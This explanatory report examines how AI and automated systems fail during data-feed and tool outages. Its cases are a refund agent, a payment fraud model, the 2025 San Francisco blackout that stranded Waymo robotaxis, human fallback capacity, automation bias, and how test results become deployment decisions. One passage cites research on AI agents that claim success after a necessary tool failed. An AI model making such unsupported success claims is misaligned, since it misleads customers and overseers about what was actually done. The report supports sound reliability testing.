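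Keys and records eliminated repeated actions, but when the software crashed just after acting, the outcome was always unclear. The simplest software had fewer unclear outcomes, presumably because it often repeated the action. The full version recorded what it was about to do and, after a crash, also checked the ticket system to see whether the action had taken effect. If the check couldn't determine this, the action stayed unresolved.

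The full version, which also kept tamper-resistant records, handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest software. Xu did not measure how much each part slowed it down. When faults prevented it from saving those records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Xu also built the test's target system to support keys and status checks, but a real payment provider may support neither.

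A red team testing the refund agent should drop the connection before the refund goes through in some tests and just afterward in others. The agent can't tell these cases apart, but a retry can produce a double refund only in the second. The team should count refunds in the payment provider's records, because the agent's own log may be wrong.

### Which other remedies work?

**Warnings in the prompt.** The ToolMaze warning raised success substantially, as the table above shows, but Kraishan found no difference after adding one line that asked the agent to check whether each result was what it expected. Among runs with a wrong value, the share in which agents noticed a problem went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The ToolMaze researchers wrote a much more specific prompt. They asked the agent whether values were reasonable and complete, suggested that there might be another way to do the task, and said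 when to stop. The errors in ToolMaze were also more obvious. But the ToolMaze researchers used the warning only in runs with faults, so they can't tell how often it would make an agent reject a correct result.

**Clearer error messages.** Woo and colleagues built software that detects a failed tool call and adds a note to the conversation with a description of the call, the error, and advice to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze tasks with error messages, the notes raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

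The notes produced no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks, where timeouts and renamed inputs had barely changed the final state, leaving little for better messages to improve. Wrong values produce no error for the software to detect.

How the software adds the note also matters. When Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call from the conversation and left only the note, Llama models made severe mistakes about when to stop. Keeping the failed call and adding the note as a new message avoided this. The note can also be wrong, because the software has to infer the type of failure from the text. If it misclassifies a lost reply as a harmless temporary error, the note could lead the refund agent to pay twice.

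**Information about alternatives.** Woo and colleagues cite an experiment in which software attached a note to each faulty result, saying what was wrong and which tools could help. The notes raised the success rate on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. *Bench2Robust* (2026) also reports large gains from giving agents a map of alternative tools and statistics on what had worked after earlier failures. Without this help, faults lowered performance in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task type in that paper, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

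*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that claim success after a necessary tool has failed. On 100 tasks with a fixed failure, agents made far fewer unsupported claims under a policy that tied their claims to the available evidence, and most of their responses were still useful. The policy wouldn't restore a failed payment lookup, but it could stop the refund agent from telling a customer that the money is on its way.

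**Retry limits.** None of these experiments compared different retry limits. Each capped the length of a run, but only to keep it from going on forever. Of the three frameworks in the MCP experiment, LangChain had the lowest cap and the highest completion rate, but it differed from the others in too many ways to attribute the result to the cap. Google's agent software has an add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times. Woo and colleagues surveyed such features in October 2026 and found no controlled test of any of them.

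A red team can fill this gap by running the same outage with limits of one, three and ten attempts. It should include outages that end after the second attempt, since a limit of one would look best if every fault were permanent. It should also check what happens when an agent reaches the limit, because the car-price run reached its limit and the user still got no explanation.

**Freshness checks.** These experiments did not test whether checking the age of data helps an agent. Gupta included stale data among the faults but did not report its effect separately. A team could test the refund agent by giving it last month's refund policy with the real date, with no date, and with today's date. A date check could catch the first version, and also the second if it rejected undated policies. To catch the third, the agent would need another source, such as the policy on the shop's website.

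## Can people and backup procedures absorb the failure?

Many fallbacks hand the case to a person. When the payment model gives an uncertain result, a reviewer decides, and when the refund agent can't look up a payment, it should pass the customer to a member of staff. This works when cases go wrong one at a time, but on December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many driverless taxis to send requests for help to the same group of people that evening.

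### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. For self-driving cars, this was in effect a data-feed outage.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had prepared for dark traffic signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check early on, out of caution, and that the check had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

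Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger service, that from about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation far exceeded the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. The timeline below combines that filing with the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and text messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

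| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to outrun the remote staff |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is holding up an ambulance |
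| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of stalled cars reach their peak |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's chief executive texts the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help, as the CPUC defines such stops. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the retrievals at 63 or more. (It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once.)

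The 96% figure counts a car as resolved whether it waited two minutes or blocked a street for an hour before driving off.

### The city's evidence and Waymo's reply

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stalled car held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

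Thirty-one calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes, which should not overwhelm a hotline, though other people may have been calling too. According to SFCTA, Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, which responders needed to report stuck cars.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA concedes it can't separate the effects of the cars from the effects of the blackout, and thinks the count is too low because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It asked the CPUC to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and test them with public agencies. The tests would include *tabletop exercises*, in which people talk through a scenario, and exercises on the road if an agency requests them.

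In reply to the commission's questions, Waymo said that not every stop involved a dark signal, since heavy traffic and other drivers' erratic behavior can also hold a car for two minutes. It said it had already fixed the problem by adding an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. It therefore saw no safety issue that called for a new rule.

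The first point is fair about the total, but it doesn't account for the ambulance. The times and places of the stops would settle much of the dispute, but Waymo treats its detailed stoppage data as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo at first withheld even the totals, citing trade secrets. The company also declined to tell the supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car.

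The fixes may well work in the next blackout, but they address dark signals, and a fleet can get stuck for other reasons. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks. Several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic, so some removals took three to four hours.

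### What regulators have done since

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also set standards for remote staff and let the DMV limit the size of a fleet. Some provisions took effect later than others.

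In July the federal road-safety regulator wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. California's governor then signed SB 1246 on September 30. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) explains that the law won't require companies to provide local technicians and notify local governments of systemwide failures until July 2028. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that companies will face penalties if their cars block responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency, which is a long time for someone waiting for an ambulance.

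The city had addressed its request to the CPUC, which has moved more slowly on emergencies than on expansion. In August the commission allowed Waymo into several more counties despite objections, including some about blocked first responders, according to Los Angeles Times' *I feel safer around a Waymo* (2026). CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft from September, covered exemptions, suspended permits, operating areas, airports and new types of vehicle, but not emergency plans. On December 3 the commission voted 5–0 for a decision on much the same subjects, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

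The DMV has shown that it will restrict a fleet. In November it barred Waymo from freeways, though for driving into a closed construction zone and reportedly failing to comply with a police traffic break (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The DMV's announcement and the accounts of SB 1246 mention many duties for companies, but no joint exercises of the kind San Francisco asked for.

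### How a queue gets out of hand

An invented case shows why the trouble in San Francisco could start so abruptly after hours of normal service. Suppose a robotaxi company has 20 remote workers and each can clear two requests a minute, so together they handle 40. During a blackout, 60 requests arrive every minute. The backlog grows by the difference:

backlog = (60 − 40) × 30 minutes = 600 requests

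A new request has to wait until the workers have cleared those ahead of it:

wait = 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes

Each request still takes one worker 30 seconds. The table shows what happens when requests arrive evenly at other rates.

| Requests per minute | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | None |
| 40 | 0 | None |
| 45 | 150 | Almost 4 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 15 minutes |
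| 80 | 1,200 | 30 minutes |

If the company normally receives 20 requests a minute, a test with 75% more would show no problem, but a test at three times the normal rate would show a 15-minute wait. The team therefore has to raise the load until the queue starts to grow, because results below that point are almost no use for predicting what happens above it.

As with the payment company's reviewers, the backlog remains after the surge ends. If requests fall to 30 a minute, the workers still need an hour to clear it.

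Both of Waymo's fixes should help limit the queue. Marking a blacked-out region reduces the number of requests, though in the invented case it would have to prevent a third of them to stop the queue from growing. The alert lets the company stop the surge sooner. In the invented case, 100 requests are waiting if the company stops the surge after five minutes, and 1,100 are waiting if it takes 55 minutes, as long as Waymo took from the start of the surge to the suspension.

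The order in which workers answer requests also matters. A car blocking an ambulance waits 15 minutes if they answer requests as they arrive, but less than a minute if they can identify it and put it first. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a form of triage.

The arithmetic leaves out two opposing effects. A waiting car can't send a second request, so the queue levels off once much of the fleet is stuck. But stuck cars also create work by blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures of the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suspects that poor handling of requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause, and suggests that workers may need to free particular cars before others. A system that treats each car separately can't easily set that order.

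### One car passes, the fleet fails

Suppose the company in the example has 5,000 cars and each normally needs help once every 500 minutes. That makes 10 requests a minute, and 20 workers look like plenty. If the cars need help independently of one another, they will practically never make more than 40 requests in a minute.

In the blackout, each car needs help about once every 83 minutes, which makes 60 requests a minute across the fleet. A tester who takes one car to a test track and switches off the traffic lights would miss the failure, because it occurs only when thousands of cars request help at once. The single car would cross most of the intersections without help. After an hour or so it would request help, a worker would answer within 30 seconds, and it would drive on. The tester could repeat the test a hundred times and the car would pass each time.

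This is a common-cause failure across a fleet, because the cars run the same software and drive in the same city. The usual way of estimating risk, by measuring one car and multiplying, assumes that the cars fail separately. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University called the San Francisco case an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The cars stopped when they were unsure, as their designers intended.

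A fleet's test result also becomes outdated as the fleet grows. If the company doubles its fleet to 10,000 cars and keeps its 20 workers, a blackout produces 120 requests a minute. The backlog after half an hour is 2,400, four times as large as before. This arithmetic supports SFMTA's request for requirements that scale with fleet size and for new plans whenever a fleet expands.

Payment companies have the same exposure. If five of them buy device data from one supplier and hire reviewers from one outsourcing firm, each might count on borrowing extra reviewers when the supplier has an outage, but all five would ask for them within the same hour.

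### Do people notice bad output?

Even with enough staff, a human fallback helps only if the staff recognize that the machine is wrong. *Automation bias*, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people miss events that an automated aid fails to report. Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. All of them had working instruments, and some also had a computer aid that alerted them to events. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

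Professionals also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Relying on senior staff to catch errors would work better than relying on beginners, but the senior radiologists still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

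About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate for long. Errors are rarer in daily use, so people have less reason to check. But a feed outage affects many outputs at once and in the same way. If the payment company's software fills in zero previous uses, its reviewers might become suspicious after seeing twenty customers in a row who appear to have new phones. If it repeats old answers, each case looks normal and reviewers may have no pattern to notice.

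Remote workers face a version of this problem. A worker who confirms that a car may cross a dark intersection probably says yes nearly every time. By the two-hundredth request, with 600 more waiting, the worker could easily say yes without looking. That worker would rank among the best on the shift if performance were measured by queue length, because skipping the check clears requests faster.

### Can they still do the job?

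People lose skills that they rarely use. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced an AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterward.

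That result is close to an outage test because it measures how experienced people perform without the tool. But nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. The payment company's current reviewers may never have judged a payment without a fraud score. The company could run a cleaner comparison by randomly choosing some reviewers to work one shift a month without the score, then comparing their accuracy in an outage drill with that of colleagues who always see it.

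Taking over also takes time, and some people need far more than others. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. Half of them did so within about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels almost 700 meters in 25.7 seconds. A procedure timed for the typical driver would not give the slowest enough time to take over.

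These drivers were sitting in the car and had a signal telling them to take over, so their times exclude the delay before anyone notices a silent failure. A remote worker must also make sense of an unfamiliar street from camera images before they can help.

### Does the backup depend on what failed?

A backup is useless if it needs the same thing that has broken. To check for this, the team can list what the normal system and the backup each need, including electricity, network connections, logins and people, and look for items on both lists. At the payment company, the simple rule still works without device data, but the reviewers would be missing some of the information they use just as more payments reached them.

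The same comparison for the blackout shows several shared dependencies. Waymo's own facilities lost power, and stopped traffic filled the streets that recovery crews needed. Remote help depends on wireless networks, and Smith points out that if the blackout had taken those down, the cars could have received no help. He had not asked whether Waymo has alternative connections.

The city's firefighters and police officers were also part of the backup, because they can move a stuck car by hand. That day the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day, and the emergency dispatchers received about 40% more. The event that stranded the cars also took up the time of the people who might have moved them. City officials and Waymo have since agreed that the cars rely too much on first responders.

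Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A second control room in another city would help if the first lost power, but not if a car lost its network connection, so the team would have to test that case separately.

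A new safeguard can add a new dependency. When Waymo marks a region as blacked out, its cars receive one more piece of outside data, which can be late or wrong. A red team should check what the cars do if the mark arrives an hour after the lights fail, or stays in place after the lights come back on.

### When is stopping dangerous?

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice. SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it can't complete its trip. Smith has argued for four years that a state should have to meet some minimum level of safety to qualify. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, should arguably count as still depending on a person to take over.

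If a car crosses a dark intersection when its software can't determine whether it is safe, it could kill someone, while a car that waits usually causes only delay. For one car on an ordinary afternoon, waiting is probably right. The case for waiting is weaker when many cars are stopped and an ambulance is behind one of them, but no single car has enough information to judge that. Someone who can see the whole fleet has to decide, and the cars need an option besides driving on and standing still. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, which takes longer than stopping but leaves the road open.

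In other systems, the harm from stopping can be less visible. If the payment company declines every transaction during an outage, it stops all fraud but also stops someone from paying for medicine. If a hospital switches off its sepsis model when laboratory results are missing, it avoids false warnings, but nurses who rely on the model may take the lack of warnings as a sign that patients are well. For each fallback, the team should ask who is harmed if the stop lasts a minute, an hour or a day, because the answer can change with the duration. Delaying a refund by an hour does little harm, but delaying it by three weeks may leave a customer unable to pay the rent.

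### How to drill the fallback

A tabletop exercise is cheap and shows whether people know whom to call and who may suspend the service. In San Francisco it might have exposed a gap in communication. Waymo's staff had said they would inform the mayor once the reported locations were clear. The locations were clear before 7 p.m., but he apparently heard only after 8. A tabletop exercise can't show how long callers would wait on the hotline, because it involves no real calls.

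To test that, the company needs real load, which it can get by replaying the requests from a past outage to remote workers at training consoles, without putting cars on the street. It should then run the replay at one and a half times and twice the original rate, until the queue grows. Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that a company can cope with an earthquake. Replays at higher rates would supply part of that proof. The rest would need an exercise on the road, with real cars to move and a fire engine trying to pass.

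The drill should measure each kind of failure separately.

| What could fail | How to test it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Raise the number of requests until the queue grows | The longest wait as well as the average |
| Attention | Mix in cases where the machine's advice is wrong | The share of wrong advice that people accept |
| Skill | Have staff work without the model | Accuracy and speed compared with earlier drills |
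| Independence | Cut power, network or logins for the backup too | Which functions stop |
| The decision to stop | Leave it to the people on duty | Time from the first sign of trouble to the order |
| Clearing up | Have responders call about a blocking car during the peak | Time until someone answers, and until the car moves |

The test needs enough planted errors to show how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers catch all of 10 wrong scores, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If they catch all of 60, that upper limit falls to about 5%. The errors should also be rare and spread over several shifts, because people who find one in every fourth case will start looking for them. For remote workers, the planted cases should include intersections where the right answer is "don't go", and these should come during the busiest part of the drill.

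The company should also decide in advance when to suspend the service, and use the drill to see whether staff do it. In the invented case, the rule might be to stop taking new passengers once 100 requests are waiting. The queue would reach 100 after five minutes, when the wait would be two and a half minutes. If the staff on duty let the queue grow to 600 because they expect it to shrink, or because nobody wants to be responsible for shutting down the service on the Saturday before Christmas, the company needs an automatic limit or a person whose job is to enforce the rule.

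## How do the results become a deployment decision?

Testers usually report their results to a manager, who decides whether the system stays in use by weighing those results against what the system does well under normal conditions.

### What a usable finding contains

A manager needs to know what goes wrong, how often, and what anyone could do about it. "The model is not robust to missing data" leaves all of that out. A more useful finding from the payment company's tests might look like this.

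| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The device supplier stops answering for six hours, and the software fills in the average |
| Evidence | A replay of last year's payments and a six-hour live test on 3% of payments, with logs and software versions |
| Harm | About 35 more frauds get through in each outage |
| Likelihood | Four outages a year, from the supplier's records |
| Detection delay | More than six hours, because nobody noticed before the test ended |
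| Remedy | An alarm on the share of payments without device data, then a switch to blocking every unusual amount |
| Owner | The head of fraud operations, who will have the alarm ready for a retest by March 1 |

Estimating the harm a failure would cause takes different evidence from estimating how likely it is. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) describe red teaming as a way to identify real-world failures and field testing as a way to find out how far those failures extend in regular use. A red team can make its stand-in for the data supplier fail in every test, but that doesn't show how often the real supplier fails.

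One person should own the finding, since a department can't promise a date. The finding also needs an interim measure until the repair is done. Uber took a median of 64 days to fix a weakness, and the payment company, with four outages a year, has roughly an even chance of another outage in that period. Until the alarm is ready, somebody could check the share of missing device data by hand every hour.

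### Five possible decisions

*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) makes approval a separate step between testing and deployment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes this step in the Air Force's traditional process, where a system that fails operational testing goes back to development and one that passes can enter service. The committee concludes that such a clear division between phases does not work for AI, because models in service keep meeting new conditions and need retraining.

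A manager has at least five options for a system already in daily use. The simplest is to approve it unchanged, which makes sense if the company can bear the losses from an outage and someone would notice one.

The manager can also approve the system within operating limits. For example, the model may approve payments automatically only while at least 95% of them arrive with device data. If the share stays below that for ten minutes, the fallback takes over. Such a limit works only if software measures the share continuously and somebody has tested the switch to the fallback.

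A third option is to fix the problem and retest. The retest should repeat the failed scenario and some that passed, because a repair can break something else. For instance, a new alarm might depend on the same network connection as the feed.

If the harm is too great to tolerate during the repair, the manager can suspend the system, as Waymo suspended its service on the evening of the blackout. The suspension order should include the condition for restarting, because otherwise the pressure to resume will grow daily even without new evidence.

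Permanently withdrawing the system is reasonable when no affordable remedy exists or when the backup does almost as well. If the payment company's simple rule caught 130 frauds a day and the model caught 140, while blocking a similar number of customers, the model would prevent an extra $5,000 of fraud a day. The company would have to weigh that against the cost of the model, the device data and the outages.

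### What an outage costs the payment company

The choice among these options depends partly on money. Suppose the device feed has four six-hour outages a year, a missed fraud costs $500, and a wrongly blocked payment costs $5. The yearly cost is

cost = *N* × [*d* × *s* + (*T* − *d*) × *f*]

where *N* is the number of outages a year, *T* is the length of each in hours, and *d* is the detection delay. The silent loss, *s*, is what each hour costs before anyone notices, and the fallback loss, *f*, is what each hour costs afterward.

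Before anyone notices the failure, the model misses 140 more frauds a day than usual, so *s* is about $2,917 an hour, ignoring a small saving from the honest customers the model stops blocking. The fallback, which blocks every unusual amount, turns away 200 more honest customers an hour than usual, which costs $1,000. It also catches slightly more fraud, which saves $417, so *f* is about $583 an hour.

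If nobody notices any of the outages, *d* is six hours:

4 × 6 × $2,917 ≈ $70,000

If somebody notices after 30 minutes and switches to the fallback at once:

4 × (0.5 × $2,917 + 5.5 × $583) ≈ $18,700

An alarm that achieved this would save about $51,300 a year, so the company should buy one that costs $20,000. Making the alarm even faster would save little more. Even instant detection would leave a cost of $14,000 because the fallback is also expensive, so the company would then gain more from improving the fallback than from speeding up the alarm.

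The result depends on several assumptions that are little better than guesses. The table changes one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Nobody notices | Noticed after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | $18,700 |
| A wrongly blocked payment costs $20 | $70,000 | $84,700 |
| 48 outages of half an hour | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| One outage of 24 hours | $70,000 | $15,200 |
| Fraud attempts double after an unnoticed hour | $153,300 | $18,700 |

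The weakest assumption is that turning away an honest customer costs $5. A customer who pays with another card costs almost nothing, while one who never returns could cost hundreds of dollars. Compared with letting everything through, the fallback prevents $80,000 of fraud a day but turns away 5,100 honest customers, so it is worth using only if each one costs the company less than about $16. At $20, noticing the outage makes the company worse off unless it also changes the fallback.

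The next two rows of the table have the same 24 hours of outage a year as the original example. If those hours are split into half-hour outages, each outage ends just as the alarm would have started to help. A supplier's promise about total downtime is therefore not enough to estimate the cost.

The last row drops the assumption that thieves behave as usual. If they discover that stolen cards are working, they will probably use more of them, so the loss from a long silent outage can grow faster than its length.

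Thirty minutes may also be optimistic. In Datadog's *Another Journey of Chaos Engineering (Stitch Fix)*, a speaker recalls a drill before the launch of a new system in which a colleague shut down every server. The team had its dashboards open and knew that the incident had begun, but it only saw the impact 45 minutes in. A 45-minute delay would raise the payment company's yearly cost to $21,000, and a two-hour delay to $32,700.

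Each hour that the company spends on the fallback because of a false alarm costs $583, so 88 such hours a year would cancel the alarm's benefit.

### Why expected cost can't settle every case

The calculation works for the payment company because its losses are financial, recur often enough to average out, and fall mostly on the company itself. It doesn't work when a failure could kill someone or cause other irreversible harm.

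Suppose a hospital's sepsis model sometimes stops receiving laboratory results. The hospital can pay $50,000 a year for extra staff to check patients by hand during these outages, or it can let the model continue on old results, which has an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a death. If the hospital counts a death as a loss of $10 million, the expected cost of using old results is $10,000 a year, which makes it the cheaper option.

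The patient who dies doesn't benefit from the $40,000 saved, and good results in other years can't make up for the death. The estimate of 1 in 1,000 is also mostly a guess, because the hospital would need about 3,000 failure-free trials to support it. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the expected cost would be $100,000 and the recommendation would reverse.

In such cases the hospital can set a fixed limit that the system must meet whatever the savings. For example, the model must not show a risk score based on laboratory results more than 24 hours old. California's requirement that robotaxi companies answer first responders within 30 seconds is also a fixed limit. The hospital can then use expected cost to choose among the options that meet its limit.

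A fixed limit also trades lives for money, only less openly than expected cost does. A limit of 24 hours instead of 12 accepts some extra risk to avoid some extra work. But the hospital has to set the limit before it sees the results, and testers can check whether the system complies. If the hospital uses expected cost alone, a manager who wants to keep the system running can adjust an uncertain probability until the calculation supports that decision.

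### Who should accept the remaining risk?

Suppose the payment company installs the alarm and a retest measures a detection delay of 30 minutes, when the pass criterion was 15 minutes. Meeting the criterion would save only about $2,300 a year, so the company may sensibly accept the result, but someone has to make that decision and sign it.

Someone responsible for both fraud losses and lost sales should make the deployment decision. That person also needs the authority to stop the system and the budget to repair it. If the testers decided, they would have a reason to play down whatever they found next. The head of fraud operations is responsible only for fraud losses, and might block every unusual payment even when that loses sales.

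OMB, the White House budget office, requires a similar arrangement for civilian federal agencies' most consequential uses of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21 calls for a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the AI. The reviewer's comments go to the person who signs to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to give that role to someone accountable for the outcome the AI is meant to serve.

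A sign-off should also expire, because the conditions behind it change. Under the memorandum, a waiver of a safeguard must be recertified every year.

The Department of Homeland Security has gone further in letting one official make exceptions. Its revised AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, waivers must still be consistent with law and governmentwide policy, and the officer must document the reasons. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that a rule with a built-in way to turn it off is not a rule, and objects that the waivers need no independent review and have no expiration date.

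The payment company's customers don't sign anything either, although some of them will be unable to pay during an outage. The written acceptance should therefore list who would be harmed, so the person signing at least has to read it.

### What a pass proves

After accepting the 30-minute delay, the payment company holds 20 surprise drills, and in every drill someone notices the simulated outage in time. This is good evidence that staff usually notice in time, but it supports the claim that they nearly always do less strongly than it appears to.

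If staff miss a fraction *p* of outages, and the drills are independent of one another, the chance of *n* clean drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 20 drills, 3/*n* gives a bound of 15%, and the exact figure is 13.9%. A single miss among the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%. To lower it to 1%, the company would need 300 clean drills, which would take twelve and a half years at two drills a month.

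Whether a 15% miss rate is acceptable depends on the decision. If staff missed 15% of real outages for the full six hours, the yearly cost would be about $26,400 instead of $18,700. That is still far below $70,000, so 20 drills are enough to justify buying the alarm. They would be far too few for a hospital that relied on staff to notice missing laboratory results.

The formula assumes that drills are independent, but they rarely are. If a tester replays the same recorded outage 20 times through the same software, the software will usually do the same thing each time, so the 20 runs provide about as much evidence as one. People vary more, but they also learn from the first few drills. If the company has four shifts, drills each of them five times, and finds that success depends entirely on who is working, it has only four independent results, and the upper bound is 53%.

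The bound also covers only outages like the ones in the drills. If every drill simulated a complete loss of data, but in a quarter of real outages the feed returns old answers, the company has no evidence of how often staff miss those. In the worst case, staff miss 15% of the complete losses and all of the others, which is about 36% of all outages.

A failed drill is easier to interpret. One unnoticed outage proves that staff can miss one, however many they have caught.

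### When to test again

If a system passes twenty drills, the results apply to the system as it was tested. Later changes to the model, the data or the workload can make them irrelevant.

OMB requires agencies to reassess AI after a *significant modification*, which it defines as a change to the system or its conditions of use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test plans to identify measures that will need re-evaluation as a system changes, such as when it gains new sensors or data feeds. The program manager must also set the criteria for new tests after the system enters service.

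| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new data feed | An outage of that feed, alone and together with the others |
| A model update | A replay without each feed, since the new model may depend on it more |
| More payments or a larger fleet | Load tests of the reviewers or remote workers |
| A supplier's move to another cloud provider | The check for dependencies that the feed and the backup share |
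| New staff or shifts | A surprise drill |
| A real outage | A replay of that outage, to compare the tests' predictions with what happened |

Fleet growth is easy to overlook because the software doesn't change. In the invented robotaxi example, doubling the fleet quadrupled the backlog. OMB's definition could cover such growth because it includes the conditions of use, but it doesn't mention size.

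A company that updates its model every week can't hold a live drill for every update, but it can run the replay automatically and save the drills for larger changes. It should compare each new model with the last one that went through the full tests, because 20 small updates can add up to a large change.

The company can't see some changes. For example, a supplier may switch cloud providers without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice of such moves. A full retest once a year would catch some of the other unseen changes.

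### Three sets of official rules

Three sets of rules, one from the European Union and two from the US government, show how far officials require this kind of testing.

| | Requires an outage test? | Can a bad result stop use? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department Manual 5000.101 | Not by name, but it requires work on failure states | Not directly, because the decision belongs to other officials | Took effect in December 2024, and still on the test office's website in March 2026 |
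| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not by name, but it requires resilience to faults | Yes, once the rules apply | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Not by name, but it requires testing before deployment | Only indirectly, because it sets no pass mark | Agencies had to comply by April 2026 |

Manual 5000.101 covers *operational testing*, in which representative users try a system under realistic conditions. According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, such manuals set requirements, while guidebooks describe how to meet them. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a military version of the refund agent.

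Several of its requirements would suit a feed-outage test. Testers must use simulation to explore failure states and see how well the system works when degraded. They must also collect data on how the system uses its sensors or data feeds, and evaluate whether users recognize unexpected behavior and react to it. But a program could meet all of these requirements by simulating a damaged sensor, without ever cutting a data feed.

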